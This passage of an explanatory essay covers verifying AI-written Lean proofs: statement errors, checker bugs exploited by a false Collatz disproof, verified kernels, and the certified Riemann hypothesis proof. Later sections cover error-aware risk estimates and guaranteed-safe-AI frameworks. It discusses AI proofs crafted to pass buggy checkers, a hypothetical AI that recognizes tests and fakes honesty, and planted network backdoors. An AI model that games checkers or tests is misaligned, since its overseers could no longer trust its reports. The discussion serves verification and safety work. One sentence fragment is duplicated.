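2. Since c is larger than b, cⁿ − bⁿ is at least (b + 1)ⁿ − bⁿ, which is more than n × bⁿ⁻¹.
3. Since n ≥ c > a and b ≥ a, n × bⁿ⁻¹ is more than a × aⁿ⁻¹, which is aⁿ.
4. So cⁿ − bⁿ is more than aⁿ, which contradicts the first line.

Lean would accept this proof, and the answers to Buzzard's other three questions would all be yes. In a real project the unwanted condition might be inside a definition thousands of lines away from the theorem.

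An extra condition does no harm if everyone can see it. Fukui rebuilt the argument about magic squares in Lean and got a theorem that depends on the unproved claim about polynomials. Lean did not detect a mistake in the sixty-page manuscript, but Fukui had to add the missing claim as a hypothesis before Lean would accept the rest. The reviewer who had thought the paper very unlikely to be correct was right.

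Definitions can also go wrong because a function in Lean has to return a value for every input, even where mathematicians would leave it undefined. In an example from Bastounis and colleagues, n is the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such n, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. Lean therefore takes n to be 0 and r = 1/(n + 1) to be 1, and accepts a proof that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, even though n, and therefore r, does not exist.

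They also prove that no program can recognise every faulty definition of this kind, even if it could solve the halting problem (determining whether any given program will ever stop). This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but we can't infer from it how often AI systems mistranslate ordinary papers, which rarely contain definitions as awkward as the ones in the proof.

Checking a statement takes longest when mathlib lacks the definitions it needs. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an unsolved problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines beyond mathlib. The file that states Axiom Math's classification theorem imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the essential definitions, including those of all 26 exceptional groups, most of which mathlib still lacks. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have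 checked these definitions carefully.

Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the classification theorem is stated correctly is that Axiom Math's system proved it. If a mistake in a definition had left a finite simple group off the list, the theorem would be false, and the system could not have proved it. This reasoning is less helpful for a mistake that adds something to the list. If the theorem is only that every finite simple group appears on the list, an extra entry would not make it false.

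Meta's attempt to formalize 26 mathematics textbooks shows that a formalization can have serious faults even when all its code compiles. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that it had produced 45,000 verified definitions and theorems. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who looked at the results. Meta had reported formalizing 56 per cent of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find any that were formalized without a fatal error. In the algebraic geometry book, Brian Nugent found that the project had proved only what was already in mathlib. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, but mostly by using other AI systems.

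OpenAI's collection has a milder problem. Buzzard counts 290 results with Lean code, and for about 38 of them (13 per cent) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open question in algebra since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard suspects that it released the collection before finishing some of the formalizations. The three papers with a sign error had no Lean code. When Buzzard wrote his post, nobody had run all the tests on many of the other papers, although he had no reason to expect failures.

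Authors are in the best position to check a statement, and they can now do so for their own papers. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow. Blanchet's tool displays each condition of a Lean theorem beside the assumption it represents in the paper, and marks conditions that are missing from the paper. An author can go through that list without reading the Lean proof. Blanchet's team ran the tool on one of its own papers, about neural causal models, proving 20 of the 29 results and refuting two that could not be repaired, though neither was a main result.

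### Does the code compile?

To compile a project, Lean has to process every file and check every proof in it, which takes special equipment when the project is very large. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because unread AI code could in principle delete his files. The computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile. The company then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on it.

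The project also has to be set up properly. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that a loose file may work on its author's computer and fail elsewhere, because Lean and mathlib change often. It also advises checking that the build includes the file with the main theorem, because otherwise the build can succeed without Lean checking the proof.

A proof that builds without errors can still be wrong. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a nonsensical proof of the theorem, a few lines long, beside the blue marks that Lean displays when it has checked a theorem. The cause was a bug in a function that extracts pieces of text, which worked incorrectly when a program asked for a piece at an astronomically large position. The bug was not in the kernel's rules. It affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the developers have since fixed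 it.

### Does the code prove that statement?

A Lean file can contain the right statement without a proof of it. The author may have left a "sorry" somewhere or added an axiom, and Lean's command for listing axioms reveals both. An author can also give any statement the name "TheRiemannHypothesis" and then prove that statement. Users can even redefine the natural numbers or the symbol for powers, so a theorem can look exactly like Fermat's Last Theorem and mean something else.

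The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It classes unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious. This is more a precaution than a description of how AI systems behave. The Lean developer Joachim Breitner reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

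that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

A tool called comparator guards against all these tricks:

1. Someone the user trusts writes the statement in a separate file, without a proof.
2. Comparator compiles the project in a sandbox and exports the finished proof as plain data, which cannot run any code.
3. Outside the sandbox, it compares the theorem in the exported data with the trusted statement.
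4. It then has the kernel check the exported proof again from the beginning.

Comparator confirmed that Anthropic's theorem matches the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in mathlib. If the trusted statement it is compared against is wrong, a project can pass this check and still prove the wrong theorem.

### Is the proof valid?

The Collatz conjecture is that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof that he had produced with the help of AI. It contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, the main independent checker, accepted it. The disproof was false, and it exploited a bug in each program.

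The kernel bug concerned inductive types, which people define by listing the ways to build their members. For example, each natural number is either 0 or the successor of another. In a nested definition, the new type also appears inside another type, as when a tree consists of a list of smaller trees. Lean's kernel translates a nested definition into a simpler one before checking it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that parts of the definition could disappear during this translation, so the kernel never checked them. Someone could put a meaningless expression there, of the kind types are supposed to rule out, and use it to prove a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the same trick could also have "proved" the Collatz conjecture.

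Nanoda did check the part that the kernel ignored, but it failed to check the name of a type in another kind of expression, and the false proof had such an expression in that part. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug about a week earlier, but the week-old version that accepted the disproof did not include the fix. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the Lean developers published a fix within an hour.

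De Moura concludes that independent checkers still work, because the false proof needed two different bugs, but that users should keep every checker up to date. Relying on independent checkers is reasonable for accidental errors, which separately written programs are unlikely to share, but less so for a proof designed to get past both checkers. AI models are good at finding bugs in checkers. Kumar could not rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

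### Checkers with proofs of their own

After the Collatz episode, OpenAI helped the Lean developers search the kernel for bugs with an AI that specializes in computer security. The AI found several more, and the developers fixed them all. Fixing bugs one at a time doesn't guarantee that none are left, so Breitner set out to build a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem.

His first checker justified each of its own steps in set theory as it checked a Lean proof. This worked for much of mathlib but was too slow for practical use. The next checker, con-leche, has a single proof that covers everything it will ever accept. Claude wrote both the program and the proof, under Breitner's close supervision.

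The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, they can all be read together as true statements about sets. A contradiction can't be read as a true statement, so con-leche can't accept a proof of one as long as set theory is consistent. The extra assurance does not make checking slower. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), con-leche checks all of mathlib in about 100 seconds.

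This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof. But con-leche would accept a false theorem only if it had a mistake of its own and a bug in the official kernel had made the kernel wrongly accept this particular correctness proof.

The correctness proof also does not cover the software that turns con-leche into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. A bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so running both checkers gives good protection against compiler bugs. Since October, a single Lean command has been able to check a project with the official kernel, nanoda, con-leche, con-ron and a fifth checker, lean4lean.

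Size is now the bigger problem. One Lean project has more than 50 million lines, and some people have proposed libraries of over a billion lines. De Moura says the current method of exporting a proof and rechecking all of it will not work at that scale.

### Paulson's criticism

Paulson sees the Collatz episode as an example of what goes wrong when a system builds too much into its kernel. Isabelle handles nested inductive types outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot produce a contradiction. He notes that Rocq has had similar bugs in its built-in treatment of recursive functions. Borrowing from Bertrand Russell, he compares assuming such features to "theft" and deriving them to "honest toil". He says Isabelle has had bugs too, and he recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle, a version of HOL Light with its own correctness proof, to anyone whose main concern is avoiding such kernel bugs.

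He is also unimpressed by independent checkers, and compares storing proof objects for them to towing a spare car that breaks down as well. Nanoda did fail on the Collatz disproof, but it caught all the kernel mistakes that OpenAI's system found soon afterwards. This is some evidence that a second checker helps, although nobody had used those mistakes to publish a false theorem.

Breitner thinks critics have exaggerated the worries about nested types, because the theory behind these types always seemed plausible and only the bookkeeping was error-prone. But in August he released a tool that moves in the direction Paulson favours. It builds any of Lean's inductive types from five basic ones and proves that the result behaves correctly. Lean's developers are also simplifying the kernel. Con-leche removes much of the immediate risk, but a smaller kernel would still be easier for people to understand.

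### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis went through all these checks. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes how Alpöge posted a four-page note on 20 November 2026 and released the proof only as Lean code, which filled 175,187 files. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) worked through Buzzard's four questions and certified both the statement and the proof.

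| Question | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement in mathlib | Correct |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it | No errors, and everyone obtained the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Comparator and a separate comparison tool in con-leche compared the theorem with mathlib's statement | Exact match |
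| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers examined the exported proof | All accepted it |

The statement is short enough to read. It concerns the zeta function, ζ, which takes complex numbers as inputs and encodes the distribution of the primes. For every complex number s, if

- ζ(s) = 0,
- s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and
- s is not 1,

then the real part of s is 1/2. The second condition excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on, where mathematicians have long known that the function is zero. Here it is right that n can be 0, because that gives −2. The third condition is needed because ζ is infinite at 1, but a Lean function has to have some value there.

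*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records many of the checks. The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, and its copy of mathlib was identical to the official one. Nanoda accepted the proof after 28 minutes, and a newer version of con-leche accepted it after just over three. Sutherland used the newer version because the older con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not process one of the types in the proof, so they neither accepted nor rejected it. The independent checks mattered because the project used Lean 4.33.1, which still had the text-cutting bug that made the nonsensical Fermat proof look valid.

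On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the proof with only about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all six kernels accepted it and that its theorems are identical to those in the original. The theorems include the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to ζ.

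Alpöge and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis. The theorem could be false only if several checkers in different programming languages, two of them with correctness proofs, were all wrong about the same proof, or if experts had misread a one-line statement that number theorists know very well.

The certification also shows both a benefit of storing proof objects and the burden that Paulson complains about. Because Lean stores them, people could export the proof once and run several different checkers on the same file, without running any of Alpöge's code. But the file takes up about 62 gigabytes, and checking it with comparator needs roughly 100 gigabytes of memory.

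### The written proof beside the formal one

A formal proof can be correct while the accompanying written proof is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a written proof that factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for the same argument in Lean. That factorization is wrong, since at x = 0 it equals −1 and the polynomial equals 1. ChatGPT returned a correct Lean proof based on the right factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who took Lean's acceptance of that proof as confirmation of the written one would have been misled.

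This happens because an AI typically revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the code proves the theorem, and has no access to the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the AI can succeed only by finding a different one.

They found mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up", or become infinite in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the size of a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean result needs m + 5 because it adds up a different series. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean code prove different bounds on the effect of pressure by different arguments.

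The Lean code proves the theorem despite both mismatches. The functions in the lemma have derivatives of every order, so requiring one more does no harm there. Bastounis and colleagues say that Lean has not checked OpenAI's written proof, so it needs refereeing like any other paper, but they don't claim it is wrong. The lack of checking matters to anyone who wants to use part of the argument. For example, the Lean code would not support applying the lemma to a function with only m + 4 derivatives.

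Translating the Lean proof back into English would not automatically show that it matches the original argument. The translation could also contain errors, and someone would still have to compare it with the original.

Friedman objects to relying on the certificate at all. He believes results that Lean has verified, but considers this essentially an appeal to authority, and says he does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. This is a good reason to want a proof people can follow, but a weaker reason to doubt the theorems, since mathematicians already rely on many published results they have never checked, most of which were checked far less thoroughly than a formal proof.

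For the Riemann hypothesis, the written proof is still missing. Rubinstein has been preparing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page draft of 22 November derives the hypothesis from thirteen numbered claims in the language of classical number theory, but does not fully prove any of them.

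## How confident can an argument make anyone if the argument itself may be flawed?

An argument can make people only about as confident in its conclusion as they are that the argument is sound, unless they have other reasons to believe the conclusion. This hardly matters for the Riemann hypothesis, because many separate programs accepted the proof. It matters a lot when a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion and only people have checked the reasoning.

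### The formula

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a report gives the chance of the catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given that". In their example, the report's figure is one in a billion and the argument looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of being unsound. The remaining unknown is how likely the catastrophe would be if the argument were unsound. The table tries four values and gives the resulting risks in chances per billion.

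| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound | Risk if sound × chance it is sound | Risk if unsound × chance it is unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 100,000 | 100,001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 0.001 | 1 |

Ord and colleagues use one in a thousand, which makes the total just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. Nearly all of that total comes from the possibility of a flaw, so if the catastrophe did happen, the report was almost certainly wrong. The possibility of a flaw accounts for most of the total unless the catastrophe would have less than about a one in a million chance even without the argument.

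Even if the report had given a smaller number, such as one in a trillion, the total in the second row would still be about one in a million.

A sound mathematical proof guarantees its theorem, so P(X | A) is zero when X means that the theorem is false. The chance that the theorem is false is then the chance that the proof is unsound, multiplied by the chance that the theorem is false if the proof is unsound. Lamport's figure of 13 per cent for papers with an incorrect result is a product of this kind.

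A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the report's figure, but there is very little room below one in a billion and a great deal above it. The same reasoning pulls extremely high estimates down. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* gives the example of an asteroid that astronomers expect to kill everyone. The predicted death toll is already the maximum, so a mistake in the calculation matters only if the asteroid is less deadly than they thought.

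### Confidence inside and outside an argument

Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, separates the confidence an argument gives from the confidence a person should have after allowing for flaws in it. Suppose an election model gives the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. The programmer may have made a mistake, or someone may have swapped the two candidates' figures when publishing them. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is worthless, and you would give the incumbent even odds without it, your confidence that the incumbent will win should be about 99.5 per cent.

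The 50 per cent in that calculation is what you would have believed without the model. Alexander argues that when an argument fails, you move back towards that starting point. In a fair lottery with a billion tickets, the starting probability that any one ticket will win is already one in a billion. Even if you have misunderstood how the lottery works, you have no reason to think a particular ticket is especially likely to win. You can therefore reasonably be extremely confident that it will lose, but it is less reasonable to be as confident in a complicated argument that an accident cannot happen.

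Evidence about the person making a judgement can lower confidence in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a doctor who has just made a diagnosis when someone points out that she has not slept for 36 hours. She has learned nothing new about the patient, but she should still be less sure of the diagnosis and check her work.

It helps to say whether a stated confidence already accounts for other people's views. The essay *In defence of epistemic modesty* gives the example of someone whose own reasoning suggests 80 per cent, but who settles on 60 per cent after considering what equally well-informed people think. If that person reports only the 60 per cent, listeners may discount it again for the same disagreement.

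### Theory, model and calculation

To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, astronomers start from a theory, such as Newton's mechanics. They then build a model by deciding which bodies to include and measuring their positions, speeds and masses. Finally, they do the calculations. Ord and colleagues use this division to break down the chance that an argument is sound:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct)

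"Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose, so Newton's mechanics can be adequate without being exactly true.

"Probing the Improbable" bases its error rate for calculations on data from hospitals, where about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses are wrong. It assumes that risk analysts are more careful, but not by many orders of magnitude, and suggests one mistake per thousand simple calculations. For whole papers, it uses retractions. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 articles in a large biomedical database, but a statistical model put the rate at between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. As in mathematics, retractions give only a minimum for the error rate. These figures come from medicine and are only a rough guide to risk analysis, but they make a one in a billion chance of error look absurd.

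Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth is 20 to 40 million years old is one of their examples of a failed theory. He calculated it from the flow of heat out of the Earth, before anyone knew that radioactive decay produces heat.

The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954 shows that a model can fail even when the people using it understand the theory. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, the bomb's designers predicted a yield of five to six megatons, but it produced 15. About 40 per cent of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, and they had not expected the rest, lithium-7, to add much. The National Interest's *America's Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People* explains that neutrons turned the lithium-7 into tritium, which is also a fusion fuel. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. One case cannot give an error rate,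 but the designers were expert physicists who knew how much was at stake.

A check may cover only part of an argument. Richard Hamming recalled a physicist asking him to check a calculation of the chance that a test bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hamming told him the arithmetic seemed correct, but he did not know whether the formulas for oxygen and nitrogen were right, since nobody could have done experiments at the energies involved. The physicist replied that he had asked Hamming to check only the arithmetic.

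### Particle colliders

Ord and colleagues apply their analysis to two particle colliders, the RHIC at Brookhaven in New York and the LHC at CERN near Geneva. Critics feared that the collisions might create a black hole, convert the Earth into strange matter, or make empty space collapse into a different state. The main reassurance was that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions, many at higher energies, without destroying the Moon or stars.

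A 1999 paper used a version of this argument to put the risk from strange matter at less than 2 in a billion per year of running the RHIC. The argument needed about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the estimated risk. Adrian Kent also found mistakes in how different versions of the paper stated the estimate.

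In 2005, after the RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in its safety case. Even if planet-destroying disasters were common, everyone still alive would be on a planet that had escaped them, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with a model of when planets form, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The corrected argument was even more reassuring than the old one.

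*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a major safety study of the LHC, spoke of probabilities of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a figure can apply only if the study's argument is sound, because no argument in physics has so small a chance of being flawed.

Ord and colleagues ask instead how small the risk would have to be to be acceptable. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive, so if 1,000 expected deaths were acceptable for the experiment, the risk would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If only one safety argument in 10,000 of this quality has a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They think it overly bold to assume the chance is that low without a further argument, and conclude that the safety report should not be the last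 word.

Their conclusion depends on the number hardest to estimate. A flaw in the report would remove a reason for thinking the LHC safe, but it would not make a disaster physically more likely. Black holes would still have to form, fail to evaporate and swallow the Earth quickly, and physicists had little reason to expect that combination. A figure well below 0.15 per cent therefore seems easier to defend than Ord and colleagues suggest. The LHC has since run for years without a disaster, but one would expect that even if the risk had been one in a million.

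### Hume's regress

In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argued in 1739 that even a mathematical demonstration gives only probability. People can make mistakes when they apply the infallible rules of mathematics, so "all knowledge degenerates into probability". The probability depends on how often the person has been right before and how difficult the question is. Merchants, for example, arrange their accounts in a way that helps expose mistakes, rather than relying only on their accountants' skill.

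Hume applied this even to the simplest sums. Nobody is completely certain of a long addition, but you can break one down into additions of two numbers. If each of those were completely certain, the total would be too, so they can't all be completely certain.

Your estimate of your own reliability may also be wrong, and so may your estimate of how good that estimate is. Hume reasoned that if every new doubt removes some confidence, endless doubts must remove all of it. He could find no mistake in this, but he did not think anyone could live by it. He concluded that people keep their beliefs because of human nature, and that reason alone would destroy them.

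*The worst ever conceived by a man of genius* (Peijnenburg and Atkinson, 2020) finds a mistake in the usual reading of the regress. That reading multiplies the chances that each judgement is right, so it leaves out cases where a belief is true even though the judgement behind it is wrong. This is the same as leaving P(X | not A) × P(not A) out of the formula for catastrophes. In one of the paper's examples, each statement has a 90 per cent chance of being true if the judgement behind it is right and a 50 per cent chance if it is wrong. The table compares the two calculations as the chain of judgements gets longer.

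| Judgements in the chain | Multiplying only | Full formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 81.0% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 84.4% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 83.5% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 83.3% |
| No limit | 0% | 83.3% |

With the full formula, each further doubt matters less than the one before, and confidence settles at five-sixths.

Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, accepts that people should allow for their own mistakes but sees no duty to keep adjusting for possible mistakes in each adjustment. Suppose you will lose $1,000 if you solve a quadratic equation wrongly, and your records show that you get 95 per cent of them right. Insurance against a mistake is then worth $50. You might recheck the records, but you probably have no record of how well you check records, so you would have no basis for a further estimate. Millican also cites the eighteenth-century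 philosopher Thomas Reid, who objected that a check with a favourable result should strengthen a belief.

Ord and colleagues apply the same doubt to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that people should take the report's figure of one in a billion at face value. The remaining 10 per cent chance that the risk is one in a million still makes the overall risk about one in 10 million, which is only ten times lower than the answer their method gives.

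### Does the formula justify distrusting every argument?

Anyone who dislikes a conclusion can say that the argument for it might be flawed. The online essay *Advancing Certainty* objects that this doubt needs its own reasons, and that "science has been wrong before" is not enough. If Kelvin made a mistake, people should identify it and avoid it, after which his failure is weaker evidence against new calculations.

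The essay also criticizes a popular test of confidence, which is to ask whether you could make a million equally well-supported statements and be wrong only once. It suggests that people fail this test partly because they imagine getting tired. De Blanc (2008), in *Infinite Certainty*, quotes a claim that nobody could reach even 99.99 per cent confidence in statements like "53 is a prime number". That seems too pessimistic for a statement anyone can check in seconds by dividing by 2, 3, 5 and 7. Most arguments about catastrophes are much harder to check. A comment on *Advancing Certainty* points to experiments in which people who said they were 99 per cent sure were wrong about 40 per cent of the time.

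The error rate of similar arguments is therefore a legitimate reason to doubt an argument, but the comparison should be with arguments that people have checked about as carefully.

Ord and colleagues also address the objection that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. They reply that, without any plausible way for this to happen, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that worries about tiny probabilities are not really relevant to AI, because the people warning of disaster give much larger probabilities. The formula also makes little difference to estimates of that size. A possible flaw that adds 0.001 percentage points doubles a risk of 0.001 per cent but raises a risk of 10 per cent only to about 10.001 per cent.

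The formula also shows that raising P(A) justifies more confidence. In the one in a billion example, suppose a second argument for safety also has a one in a thousand chance of being unsound, independently of the first. The chance that both are unsound is then one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both are unsound is still one in a thousand, the total chance of catastrophe falls from about one in a million to two in a billion. But if both arguments rely on an assumption that has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the total is about one in 10 million.

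The LHC safety study by Steven Giddings and Mangano has several layers of this kind:

1. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once.
2. If they did not evaporate, they would probably keep any electric charge. The Earth would then have stopped the charged ones that cosmic rays make, and it has survived.
3. If they were stable and had no charge, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

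Each layer matters only if the ones before it fail. Together they are much stronger than any one alone, though the second and third are not completely independent because both depend on what cosmic rays produce.

Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and testing whether a method correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents. They suggest setting up one team to assess the risk and another to argue that the danger is real, with each criticizing the other's work in turn.

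How much a check helps depends on where the doubt is. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that the theory is adequate, a 90 per cent chance that the model is, and a 90 per cent chance that the calculation is correct. The argument then has about an 80 per cent chance of being sound. A formal proof that removed all doubt about the calculation would raise this to 89 per cent, and nearly all the remaining doubt would be about the model.

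## Can an alignment argument be machine-checked?

A proof assistant can check whether the conclusion of an alignment argument follows from its assumptions, but not whether those assumptions are true of a real AI system, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

Take the argument that an AI system will be honest in use because it never slipped up in tests that would have caught a system only pretending to be honest. It contains:

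- **Definitions** of an honest answer, of a slip, and of a situation that is enough like the tests.
- **Deductions**, such as this one: a pretender would have slipped, this system did not slip, so it is not a pretender.
- **Claims that the definitions fit the real system**, such as the claim that a pretender really would have slipped.

Lean could check the deduction in one line. But the claim that any pretender would fail at least one test would be false if a pretender could recognize the tests and pass them all. Whoever formalizes the argument has to enter that claim as a hypothesis, as Fukui had to do with the missing claim about polynomials. Readers can then see exactly what the argument assumes, but they have no more reason to believe the assumption.

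### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose to make the assumptions mathematical too. In their framework, a world model describes how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification, or at least that the chance of it violating the specification is below some limit.

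They want proof mainly because testing can miss serious faults. Testers spent months on ChatGPT before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. A network could also contain a planted backdoor that is practically impossible to find without knowing the trigger. A proof can cover every input, including those no tester thought of. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. This supports relying on theory as well as tests, though bridge builders reduced the failure rate without formal proofs.

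### The framework on a water tank

Suppose a controller fills a tank that holds 100 litres. Every minute it reads the level, in whole litres, and runs the pump for that minute if the level is 90 or less.

The world model is that the pump adds at most 6 litres in a minute when it runs and nothing when it is off. Drawing water only lowers the level, so the model can leave that out. The specification is that the tank never holds more than 100 litres. Lean can serve as the verifier:

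```lean
def newLevel (level inflow : Nat) : Nat :=
  if level ≤ 90 then level + inflow else level

theorem no_overflow (level inflow : Nat)
    (h1 : level ≤ 100) (h2 : inflow ≤ 6) :
    newLevel level inflow ≤ 100 := by
  unfold newLevel
  split <;> omega
```

The command "split" separates the two cases, and "omega" does the arithmetic. If the pump runs, the new level is at most 90 + 6 = 96. If it doesn't, the level doesn't change. So a tank that starts with 100 litres or less never overflows.

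The hypothesis h2 is a claim about the pump that Lean accepts without proof. If someone installs a pump that adds 15 litres a minute, the level can reach 105. The proof also assumes that the sensor is accurate, but no hypothesis states this, because the definition uses the true level instead of the sensor's reading. The specification is also incomplete, since a controller that never runs the pump would satisfy it.

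Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps, the system meets the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the tank model has a one in a million chance of being wrong in any minute, the guaranteed probability of meeting the specification over a year (525,600 minutes) is only about 59 per cent.

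### The framework on a general-purpose model

| Component | Water tank | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| World model | How much water the pump adds | What people do with the chatbot's answers, and what happens as a result |
| Safety specification | Never more than 100 litres | Never give harmful advice |
| Verifier | A few lines of Lean | A proof that covers every possible conversation |

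Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. Whether advice does harm also depends on many facts about the person who receives it. One could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it believes to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. An easier measure that usually correlates with harm may stop doing so once a capable system optimizes for that measure.

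The world model would have to include people, whom nobody can predict accurately. The framework handles this by specifying a set of things a person might do and requiring a proof that holds for all of them. This avoids false precision, but if the set includes everything a person might conceivably do, almost any advice could end badly. Proving anything useful requires narrowing the set, which means making a claim about people that could be wrong.

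Proofs about a large network itself are also far out of reach. Tegmark's *Provably Safe AI* describes getting around this by extracting the algorithm a network has learned, rewriting it as ordinary code, and verifying the code. In its example, the network had learned to add numbers. Dalrymple and colleagues instead propose checking each output before it takes effect. Nobody then has to understand the network, provided the verifier can prove the necessary properties of the output. This is promising when the output is a program or an engineering design, but much less so when it is advice.

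### What the projects had achieved by 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally directed. According to its revised thesis (Ammann, *Safeguarded AI*, May 2026), the programme set out in 2024 to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. The organizers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that verify what it does.

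ARIA has since cancelled the phase of the programme that would have paid a team to develop specialized AI for the work, and moved £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were likely to acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA also dropped a planned second phase on physical systems in favour of cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page says that rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Ammann, who has taken over as director, now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely.

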